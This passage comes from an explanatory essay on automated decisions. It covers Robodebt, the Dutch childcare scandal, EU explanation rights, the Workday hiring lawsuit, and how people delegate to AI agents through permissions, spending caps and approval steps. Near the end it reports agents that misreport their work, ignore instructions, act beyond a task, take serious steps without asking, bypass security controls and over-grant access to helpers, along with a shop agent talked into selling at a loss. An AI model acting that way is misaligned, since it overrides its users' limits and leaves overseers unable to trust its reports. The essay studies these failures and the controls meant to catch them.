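Real policing is less extreme, because victims report many crimes regardless of where police patrol. The risk is greatest for offences that police mostly discover themselves. In a 2016 simulation, Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published crime-forecasting method to drug arrests in Oakland, California. The method would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. A field trial in Los Angeles compared a similar method with human analysts and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. But if the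 analysts' choices reflected past patrols, this result doesn't show that either approach was fair.

Lenders see repayment only from the applicants they approve, a problem called selective labels, so a mistaken refusal can go uncorrected for years. Approving a small random sample of the applicants they would otherwise refuse costs some money, but it is the most direct way to find out whether the refusals are still right.

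### What to monitor, and when to stop

The delay before a mistake becomes visible should determine how often to check. The triggers below are starting points for a lender or seller to adjust:

| What to watch | How often | A reasonable trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and size of trades, payments or price changes | Continuously, with an automatic stop | A movement larger than any seen in testing |
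| Mix of applicants compared with the training data | Weekly | Average income or score outside its range for the past two years |
| Missed first payments | Monthly | More than chance would plausibly produce |
| Actual default rate at each score | Quarterly, as loans age | Defaults above the break-even rate near the threshold |
| Cases just on the favourable side of a threshold | Monthly | A cluster that wasn't there before |
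| Outcomes in a random sample of refused cases | Quarterly | Refused people do as well as accepted ones |
| Prices compared with costs | Quarterly | Costs fall but prices, including rivals', don't |

After the flash crash, regulators chose a simple rule. The chair of the SEC told Congress that month that the exchanges had proposed pausing trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by more than 10 per cent within five minutes.

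A bank can calculate how many missed payments should trigger an alarm. Suppose it makes 2,000 loans a month and expects 1 per cent of borrowers, or 20 people, to miss the first payment. That number would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so an alarm set at 34 would sound falsely only once in a few decades. If the true rate doubled, the alarm would probably sound in the first month. If the rate rose by half, the alarm might take about four months to sound. A lender making 200 loans a month would often miss even a doubling for most of a year, so small organisations need to pool data or rely on other signs.

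In early 2020, payment holidays kept missed payments out of credit records, and average credit scores rose. Statistics alone would have misled lenders. Somebody therefore needs permission to stop the software in response to news, before a problem appears in the data.

When conditions change, handing every case back to people may not be possible. Khoei found that automated lending fell by only 2.6 percentage points after the pandemic began, because lenders had too few underwriters and training new ones took time. Fully automated lenders had no underwriters at all. During the flash crash, according to the regulators' report, some firms returned to manual trading but could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. A workable plan first reduces the load on staff. A lender might pause its riskiest loans, cut the maximum size of the rest and send staff only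 the cases near the approval threshold. The lender also needs to give those staff a regular share of cases in normal times, so that they still know how to decide them.

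## Responsibility, explanation and appeal

A lender can learn from monitoring that its refusals have been wrong on average, but a refused applicant needs someone who is responsible for the decision in her own case and can change it. Australia and the Netherlands both gave people a right of appeal, yet officials in both countries still demanded payment of false or ruinous debts for years.

### Robodebt

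From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments from people it suspected of under-reporting their wages. Payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the department took its wage figures from yearly tax records. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of an investigation into six people involved, sets out how the department bridged the gap:

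1. It divided the person's yearly wages evenly among the fortnights.
2. It compared this average with the wages the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
3. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they hadn't under-reported.
4. If they didn't prove it, the department demanded repayment.

An invented claimant earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and claims no benefits. She then loses her job, and for the next 13 fortnights she correctly reports no wages and receives A$500 each time. For simplicity, this example assumes that the first A$100 of wages doesn't affect the benefit and that each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

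| For each fortnight on benefits | True figures | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | A$0 | 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | 500 − 0.5 × 900 = A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

The supposed debt comes to A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, but she owes nothing. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings over a tax year, because it doesn't coincide with the academic year.

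The result also depended on an employer's paperwork. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), found that the department often spread wages over whatever employment period the employer had given. If this woman's employer entered July to December, no wages would fall in her months on benefits, but if it entered the whole tax year, she would get the bill.

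Exact dates wouldn't have protected casual workers. Someone on benefits all year who alternates between earning A$2,000 one fortnight and nothing the next is due A$500 in 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, a total of A$6,500. Averaging their income gives 26 payments of A$50, a total of A$1,300, which creates a false debt of A$5,200. The errors don't cancel out because a benefit can't fall below zero. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed government data for the Royal Commission, found that recipients' incomes were not stable over the year.

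The software's own fault was narrow. Its designers had used averaged income as a poor substitute for the figure that mattered, much as the hospital software used spending in place of sickness. The software did its arithmetic correctly and involved no prediction or machine learning. Staff had seldom averaged incomes before, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement, according to the legal magazine LSJ. The new scheme made averaging routine and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes by finding payslips from as far back as 2010.

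Officials did much worse than choose a bad formula. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with social security law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled another department while the proposal was being drafted, and that in 2017 a second intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful, and the department resumed it. The Commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated. It referred nobody for prosecution, because prosecutors couldn't have used key admissions in court.

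The law supported the claimants because it required fortnightly figures, but its enforcement failed. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme continued. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the department did not appeal to a higher level, where a defeat would have been harder to ignore. It could therefore keep sending the same letter to other claimants after losing a case. In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts from averages alone, after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process broke the law.

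TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* puts the total cost of Robodebt repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion, including a final settlement of A$475 million. A court approved that settlement in June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The Royal Commission linked Robodebt to at least three suicides.

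### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked the claims later. Until 2019 it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, or demanded enormous repayments for small mistakes. Some families lost their homes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Most of the financial damage came from an all-or-nothing rule. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and those who could not document their full share lost the whole allowance. Suppose a year's care cost €12,000, the allowance covered €10,000, and a mother could document only €1,500 of her €2,000 share. If the authority had cut her allowance in proportion to the missing €500, it would have reclaimed about €417, but under the rule it reclaimed all €10,000.

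From 2013 the authority used a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk of error, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The model gave staff no reason for a high score, so reviewers knew only that something about the family was supposedly suspicious.

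The model therefore exposed foreign parents to more checks, under a rule that could make any check ruinous. The model did not calculate what parents had to repay, and it did not select all the victims. In one investigation, officials stopped the allowances of about 300 families because those families had used the same childminding agency. Officials also withheld documents from parents trying to appeal, and refused ordinary payment plans to people they had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence. In 2017 one of the authority's lawyers warned that it had acted unlawfully and should compensate parents, but her managers did not follow her advice.

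Dutch law was much more to blame than Australian law. Parliament had passed a strict statute without a hardship clause, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of it for years, until October 2019. A clear explanation of income averaging would have let an Australian claimant challenge the calculation with her payslips, but a Dutch mother who owed €10,000 would still have owed it even if she had understood exactly why.

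### When a score counts as a decision

The best-known protection against automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

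The word "solely" gives organisations an obvious way to avoid the rule. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how the agency had calculated the score, it described its method in general terms, kept the weights secret and argued that the lender had made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would have owed the woman no explanation, and the lender couldn't have given her one because it didn't know how the score was produced. The court did not say how strong the reliance must be. A bank that refuses 95 of every 100 people with a low score would probably meet the test, but one that treats the score as one fact among ten might not.

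In February 2025 the same court ruled on what such a person may learn. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Lawyers had argued for years over whether EU law contained a right to an explanation, since the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's non-binding preamble. The court found the right in Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

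The customer could therefore demand an account of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither the formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that the company might show how different data would have led to a different result. If the company claims the details are a trade secret, it must give them to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

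In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

### Other rules in late 2026

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone is harmed, but lawmakers have postponed the most relevant ones. The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR's Article 22, though some of its narrower rules are older and more specific.

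| Rule | What it requires | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits | Risk management, good data, records and a design that lets people oversee the system | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | The same duties | From 2 August 2028 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Allows most automated decisions, with notice, human review on request and a right to contest; stricter for sensitive data such as health | Replaced Britain's version of Article 22 |
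| US federal credit rules | A lender must give the specific main reasons for a refusal; "your score was too low" is not enough | In force since the 1970s |
| California privacy regulations | Notice and an explanation when software replaces human judgement on loans, jobs, housing, education or health care | From January 2027 |
| California employment law | No firing decisions by AI alone | Adopted in September 2026 |

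The American credit rules apply whether software or a loan officer made the decision, so there is no need to argue over whether it was "solely" automated. This may be why American lenders were used to giving reasons decades before the debate over a right to explanation. States are also limiting the defenses available to employers that use AI. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October 2026 employers in Connecticut can no longer cite their use of AI as a defense against a discrimination claim.

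### Mobley v. Workday

None of these rules settles whether the company that sells the software shares responsibility for what it does, but an American lawsuit may. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used hiring software from Workday. He got none of the jobs, and several rejections came within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

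In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* go ahead. She rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley hadn't shown that it finds workers for employers. But an employer's agent can be liable if the employer has delegated a traditional part of its work to it, such as rejecting applicants. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes her reasoning that, on Mobley's account, the software was recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than merely applying employers' criteria "in a rote way". A spreadsheet that deletes everyone without a driving licence would presumably count as applying criteria by rote.

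Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let those of disparate impact proceed, as The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports. To win on disparate impact, the applicants must show that the tools disadvantaged a protected group, but need not show that anyone intended this. In May 2025 she provisionally let other older applicants join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 she ruled that claims under California law could proceed even if the applicants or the jobs were in other states, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026).

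The current dispute is over whether the applicants can sue as a group. They asked for this in September 2026, arguing that the case was too expensive and complex for separate lawsuits to be realistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). Their main argument, as Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* summarises it, is that Workday gave all its customers the same screening technology, so a court can decide once for everybody whether it discriminates.

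Workday replied on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its case:

- Employers switch the features on, configure them and decide whom to reject.
- Two different companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data.
- For most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that the software ever scored them.
- Applicants report the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not.

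The last point is weaker than it looks, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. A fair test would compare how often older and younger applicants got through at each kind of employer, but nobody can do that yet because the data Workday handed over do not include ages. The third point identifies a real gap in the evidence, but applicants could hardly have filled it, since employers rarely tell them whether software has ranked them. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated or that Workday is liable.

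Holding vendors liable gives them a strong reason to check results across their thousands of customers, which they are best placed to do. Without that liability, each applicant has to pursue hundreds of employers, and each employer can say that it trusted the vendor's tests. Even if vendors can be liable, contracts can still push the loss onto the person harmed, as Doctronic's terms in Utah tried to do.

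### Whether a usable reason is owed

A refused applicant can mean several things by "why?". The most practical answer is the smallest change that would have produced a yes. In symbols, the lender looks for altered facts x′ that

minimise c(x, x′), subject to q(x′) < t

Here x stands for the applicant's actual facts, c for how hard the change would be, q for the predicted risk and t for the threshold. The search leaves out anything the applicant can't alter. Suppose a woman's predicted risk is 14 per cent and the threshold is 10. Paying off £3,000 of card debt would bring her to 9 per cent. Being ten years older would do the same, but she can't act on that reason.

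The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe people explanations because without them nobody can plan around the rules or object when officials get the facts wrong. Robodebt supports her second point. Opponents reply that accuracy helps people more. Alex John London, an ethicist who writes on medicine, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked, and were right to, because they had good evidence that it worked. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubt that explanations are the right remedy, because people harmed by a decision mostly want somebody to put it right, and an explanation may not help with that.

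Requiring a model to be explainable may make it less accurate, and how much less is partly an empirical question. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that on orderly data, such as credit files, simple models often do as well as complicated ones. The New York bail study partly supports her, because an older and fairly transparent method also beat the judges, though by less than machine learning did. Even with a complicated model, a lender can compute the smallest change that would get an applicant approved, such as paying off a debt, though the answer may be out of date by the time she has made the change.

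Where there is a cost, it can be weighed against the mistakes that reasons help people to correct. Suppose a simple model gets 150 of 1,000 decisions wrong and a complicated one gets 140 wrong, and half the mistakes in each case are wrongful refusals. If one in five of the 75 people wrongly refused by the simple model uses the stated reason to win an appeal, 135 mistakes remain and the simple model comes out ahead. If only one in ten does, about 143 remain and it comes out behind. (This assumes that nobody wins an appeal against an unexplained decision, and that appeals never overturn a correct one.)

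That suggests the answer depends on the decision. Someone refused a benefit often knows facts that the agency lacks, such as which months she worked, so giving her a reason is worth some loss of accuracy. A woman whose mammogram the software has misread can't add anything to the image, so she is better off with the more accurate reader, even if it gives no reasons.

### Whether people explain themselves any better

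People readily give reasons for their decisions, but these may not be the real reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They said they had chosen on quality, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered.

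Human involvement can also make an algorithm's result harder to explain. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work in or around American pretrial services, where officers prepare the risk scores that judges see. Officers in Virginia may override a recommendation if they justify the change to the court in writing. Many workers said they also shaped scores in other ways, some of which left no digital trace. For example, the score depended partly on whether the defendant had a job of at least 20 hours a week, and one officer counted informal work that a colleague might not. Some defendants had no score because jail staff hadn't arranged the interview, and a judge could take the gap as a sign that the defendant had refused to cooperate. The formula would not show a defendant how an officer had shaped the score or why it was missing.

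So people don't meet the standard that critics set for algorithms, if that standard is a true account of what caused the decision. Software does better in one respect, because an investigator can run the same application through it a thousand times, changing one fact each time, which nobody can do with a loan officer. But a tribunal can test an official's written reason. If she writes that a claimant earned A$1,000 a fortnight, a payslip can prove her wrong, whatever actually led to her decision. Giving reasons that can be tested is a good standard for both officials and software, and a secret score doesn't meet it.

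### Why a signature may change nothing

Many of these laws rely on a person to catch the algorithm's mistakes. If an employee signs each refusal, the employer can say that it didn't decide "solely" by machine, and Article 22 no longer seems to apply. European regulators have tried to prevent this by issuing guidance that a token gesture doesn't count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An outsider who sees only the signature can't tell whether the review met that standard.

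Good faith isn't enough either. The Dutch staff did review the files, but they didn't know why the model had flagged a family, and the rule they applied was harsh. A reviewer who sees the same data as the software, for a minute or less, has little basis for disagreeing. She may also fear being blamed for a wrong override, as the Polish clerks did. Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that require human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. He warned that the requirement can make things worse, because it lets an agency adopt a flawed system and blame the staff who sign.

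The evidence on overrides shows that some people improve on an algorithm's decisions, mainly when they have information the algorithm lacks. An agency can test whether its own reviewers do by adding cases with deliberate errors to their workload. If the reviewers catch only 3 of 50, their approval provides little real check on the algorithm.

An appeal to somebody new has a better chance because the person affected can bring new facts, but few people appeal. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that patients and doctors appealed against about 12 per cent of Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals of treatment requests in 2023. The insurers fully or partly reversed about 82 per cent of the refusals they reconsidered. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the unchallenged refusals were probably wrong less often. But if one in five of them was wrong, more patients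 lost treatment by not appealing than won it back by appealing. To find such mistakes, an agency has to reopen a random sample of the refusals that nobody challenged.

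## Handing over actions to AI agents

A lending algorithm answers one question about each applicant, and its work ends there. An AI agent receives a goal and has to find its own way to it. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to arrange a two-day meeting in Leeds for 30 people, for less than £6,000. She hasn't told it which hotels to try, or what to do if the best one wants a deposit by noon. The agent works in a loop:

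1. It breaks the goal into tasks, such as finding rooms, comparing trains and inviting people.
2. It chooses an action and carries it out with a tool, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card.
3. It reads the result, for example a hotel's reply that it has no rooms left.
4. It revises its plan and acts again, until it concludes that it has finished or can't go on.

The agent makes predictions throughout, such as whether a cheaper hotel will still have rooms tomorrow. It also makes judgements the manager never thought to specify, such as whether saving £800 justifies a 20-minute walk from the station.

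### Small errors over many steps

If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, it will complete a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time. If it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it will fail nearly two-thirds of 20-step tasks.

An agent can do better than this because it can check the results of its actions. If it detects and corrects nine in ten of its mistakes, its success rate on the 100 steps rises to about 90 per cent. But the next result doesn't always reveal a mistake. If the agent records a March meeting as being in May, every later booking will go through but be for the wrong month.

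Some mistakes also can't be undone. The agent can rewrite an invitation only until it is sent, and a hotel may keep the deposit on a mistaken booking. The manager can reasonably let the agent search and draft freely, and keep the few irreversible actions for herself.

### Permissions, spending caps and approval steps

People limit agents mainly by controlling which tools they can use, how much they can spend and when they have to ask. Each limit leaves a gap that another can cover:

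| Limit | For the meeting in Leeds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The agent can read the calendar and draft emails, but can't send them | It copies a private appointment into a draft |
| Spending cap | £500 for any one booking and £6,000 in total | Without the total, 20 bookings could cost £10,000 |
| Approval step | The manager confirms any payment that she can't get back | She confirms it without reading it |
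| Time limit | The agent stops after two hours | It stops with the hotel booked and the trains not |

A spending cap on an AI agent can be written into its instructions or set as a limit on the card it pays with. The agent may misread or ignore the instruction, but the bank will decline any payment over the card's limit.

Approval steps take up the time that delegation was supposed to save. If the agent takes 200 actions and the manager spends 30 seconds approving each, she spends 100 minutes on approvals, so delegating the hotel booking saves her little or no time. If she approves only the six payments, she spends three minutes and is more likely to read each request.

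Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats authority as a matter of degree. An organisation mixes the AI's recommendation with one from an established method that it has already checked:

decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × established recommendation

If the AI recommends ordering 400 boxes of paper and the usual formula gives 300, the organisation can mix the two figures. With a weight (α) of 0.25 on the AI's figure, it orders 325. It raises α as the AI's record improves. Dixon advises against basing α mainly on the AI's stated confidence, since that is only the AI's own report. In his simulations, adjusting α over time worked best overall, but a simpler rule did better when the AI was persistently poor. Mixing suits quantities such as orders and investments, but it doesn't help with all-or-nothing actions such as sending an email.

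### A rule for imperfect agents

These limits reduce the damage an agent can do, but the manager still has to decide whether to use one. Economists including Philippe Aghion, Jean Tirole and Wouter Dessein have studied a similar problem in firms, where a boss considers leaving a decision to a subordinate who knows more but wants something slightly different. In their terms, the manager is the principal, the person the agent acts for.

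Suppose she must choose how many hotel rooms to reserve, and the harm grows with the square of the error, so that being wrong by four rooms is four times as bad as being wrong by two. Her own errors average zero and have a variance of h², so her average loss is h². The agent's errors have a variance of s², but it also aims b rooms too high, perhaps because its designers worried about complaints from guests without a room. If e is its error on a particular occasion, its average loss is

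E[(b + e)²] = b² + 2b × E[e] + E[e²] = b² + s²

The middle term disappears because e averages zero. She should therefore hand over the decision when

b² + s² < h²

With h² = 9 and s² = 4, the rule gives these results:

| Gap between their aims (b) | Agent's average loss | Manager's average loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 | Hand over |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | Hand over |
| 2.5 | 10.25 | 9 | Keep |

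The two are equal when b is about 2.24. If b is above 3, she should keep the decision even if the agent makes no random errors.

Uncertainty about the agent's aims also makes the agent less attractive. If the manager thinks b is equally likely to be 1 or 3, its average is still 2, but b² averages 5. The agent's expected loss rises from 8 to 9, and its advantage disappears.

The rule leaves out the cost of supervision, and the loss of human effort that Athey and colleagues modelled. It also assumes that the manager and the agent face the same decision, which is often untrue when the agent can do things she can't.

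### Accuracy, alignment and reach

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, add a factor they call reach, meaning the options and problems open to the agent. They weigh it against the agent's accuracy and its alignment (how closely its aims match the principal's).

They first argue that a principal should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if she would agree with the agent almost completely. Once she learned what it believed and wanted, she would have to rank the options as it does. If she and the agent would rank two options differently, one possible decision would be a choice between just those two, and she would regret leaving it to the agent.

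Handing over a particular kind of decision is much less demanding. In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so on her own she always opens it. Bob can look in another box and rule out one of the three amounts. But compared with Alice, he overvalues opening the box by 4 or undervalues it by 3, with equal probability.

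Alice gets an average of 1.92 if Bob decides and 2 if she decides herself, so she should not leave the decision to him. If Bob wanted exactly what she wants, letting him decide would give her 2.33. His information therefore raises her average by 0.33, but his different aims lower it by 0.41.

In another example, Bob has the same aims and information as Alice but can reach more boxes. Alice can reach three, worth 2, 0 and 0 to her on average if she opens only those worth opening. Bob can reach two more, worth 2.5 and 5. If each encounters one of their available boxes at random, Alice averages 0.67 and Bob 1.9. She should be willing to pay him up to 1.23, although he is no better at choosing.

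Giving an agent more access can also make things worse. An agent with the company's bank login can find a better deal, or lose more money than the manager could have spent by mistake. Permissions and caps are useful partly because they prevent the worst outcomes while still allowing most of the good ones.

Herrmann and his co-authors assume that both the principal and the agent weigh probabilities and payoffs consistently, though they accept that AI systems built on neural networks rarely do. Nobody can measure an office agent's alignment precisely, either. Their practical advice still holds despite both problems. A principal should ask whether an agent is good enough for one type of task with one set of tools, and expect the answer to change when the agent gets another tool.

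### A shop run by an agent

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic, working with the AI safety evaluator Andon Labs, let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, which staff called Claudius, had to manage the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy.

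The programmer Simon Willison quotes some of the AI agent Claudius's instructions in *Project Vend*. Claudius was to make a profit by selling popular products bought from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Anthropic also told it roughly how much stock would fit and asked it not to order far more. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers on the messaging service Slack and change prices.

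Anthropic reported that employees talked Claudius, an AI agent that set a shop's prices, into selling goods at a substantial loss, particularly tungsten cubes, and that the shop lost money over time. A minimum price in the checkout software, like the one that ordinary pricing programs use, would have prevented the loss-making sales even if the agent's judgement had been no better.

For a second round, Anthropic upgraded the model, gave it software for keeping track of customers and put it under a "CEO" agent called Seymour Cash, which set business goals and approved strategies. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes the results as mixed, though direct discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. MarketNews' *Project Vend* reproduces Anthropic's account, in which weeks with a negative profit margin became rare as the project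 continued and expanded to New York and London.

The shop clearly improved, but Anthropic kept changing the set-up, so nobody can tell how much the new boss contributed. Better software or a better model could account for much of the gain. The test was also unusual because customers teased the shopkeeper for fun, although fraudsters would have tried harder.

### Bargaining through agents

Anthropic then had agents act for both buyers and sellers. In December 2025, according to Claw Times, 69 employees took part in a week-long market with a budget of $100 each. Claude first interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they liked to negotiate, then turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent. The agents wrote listings, haggled and closed deals without checking with anyone, so the budget and the interview were the main limits on them.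 Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each.

Participants didn't know that Anthropic was also testing what happens when some people have better agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that Anthropic ran four versions of the market. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50 per cent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

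People with the stronger model got objectively better results. The models were assigned at random, so people's bargaining skill is unlikely to explain the difference. Yet VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the two groups rated the fairness of their deals almost identically, at 4.05 out of 7 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. The choice of model also mattered more than whether people told their agents to be polite or aggressive.

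Nobody noticed because someone whose agent pays £60 for a bicycle never learns that a better agent would have paid £50. A marketplace could detect the pattern by comparing thousands of buyers. Lenders likewise never learn whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid.

All the participants worked for one company and traded small items, such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, with colleagues. The experiment is good evidence that a worse agent can cost its user money without the user noticing. It doesn't show how large the loss would be on a house or a supply contract.

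### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked at what goes wrong when people use agents for their own work. They collected 163,487 posts from eight forums on the website Reddit, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model found 4,367 posts in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect. They left out cases in which the agent simply wasn't capable of the task. The posts contained 6,623 failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 types, including these:

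| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Reported doing something it hadn't done | 10.3% |
| Used far more resources than the task deserved | 9.1% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a serious step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

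These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail. Most of the posts came from programmers, and people rarely write about a task that went well. Still, users complained over three times as often about agents that didn't ask as about agents that asked too much, which suggests that many would accept a few more approval steps.

Mittal and her co-authors then showed examples of the failures to 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five types. Users generally thought the most serious failures were also the hardest to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control among the most serious, at 4.24 out of 5, but only 5 of the 17 people who rated it had experienced it.

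Part of this pattern may come from unfamiliarity. People who hadn't experienced a failure but thought it plausible rated it as more serious and harder to notice than people who had. The counts of experienced failures can also be too low, since a user who never noticed that an agent had switched off a security control would report that it had never happened.

The most common long-term remedy, at 36 per cent of suggestions, was to rewrite the agent's instructions, which is a weak defence against an agent that ignores instructions. Other users restricted the agent's permissions or checked its work. One participant, whose agent had changed code outside its task, now reads the changes before accepting them instead of relying on the agent's summary. Another sets time limits and makes the agent get approval before it expands a task.

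### Agents in charge of other agents

An agent becomes the principal of another agent when it gives that agent part of its own goal. Trumpler and colleagues describe systems in which an "orchestrator" agent receives the overall objective and gives smaller ones to other agents. For the meeting in Leeds, it might have one agent arrange hotels and another arrange trains. The office manager is still responsible for the result, but she no longer writes the hotel agent's instructions.

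Small differences in aims can add up along the chain. Suppose the orchestrator aims 1.5 rooms higher than the manager wants, and the hotel agent aims 1 room higher than the orchestrator wants. With the variances used earlier, either gap alone would justify delegation. Together they come to 2.5, and the manager would do better to book the rooms herself. (If the gaps had pointed in opposite directions, they would have partly cancelled out.)

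Authority can also multiply when one agent delegates to others. If the orchestrator has a £6,000 limit and passes the same limit to three other agents, they could spend £18,000 between them. A safer system deducts each agent's budget from the orchestrator's and never lets an agent grant a permission it doesn't have. Mittal and colleagues found 42 complaints about agents that created unnecessary helpers or gave them too much access. These were under 1 per cent of the failures, but users rated this type as serious and hard to notice.

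Problems can also go unreported when agents summarise each other's work. If each agent leaves out one problem in ten when it summarises the work below it, about 73 per cent of the problems will reach a person after three summaries.

Trumpler and colleagues tested agents in the beer distribution game, a simulation in which each company in a supply chain orders from the next. Companies closer to the factory did better with more autonomous agents, while those closer to the customer did worse. Across the whole chain, autonomy was only weakly linked to costs.

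### Doing the work in AI laboratories

The companies that build agents have gone furthest in using them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how these companies are handing over their own research to agents. The report argues for new disclosure rules, and most of its figures come from the companies' own publications. It comes from Apollo Research, which has tested monitoring systems for Anthropic and OpenAI.

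Pistillo and his co-authors distinguish between doing the research, reviewing it and deciding what happens next. The companies have handed most of the research itself to AI agents. Anthropic said in November 2026 that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the code the company was adding to its software. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour.

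Anthropic also rates its research on a six-step scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the results. The share of research it leads rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The companies choose what to measure and publish, and the amount of code is a poor measure of how much useful research it produced. Outsiders have trouble checking what the companies report, because the published version of the most extensive independent assessment leaves out most of the decisive evidence.

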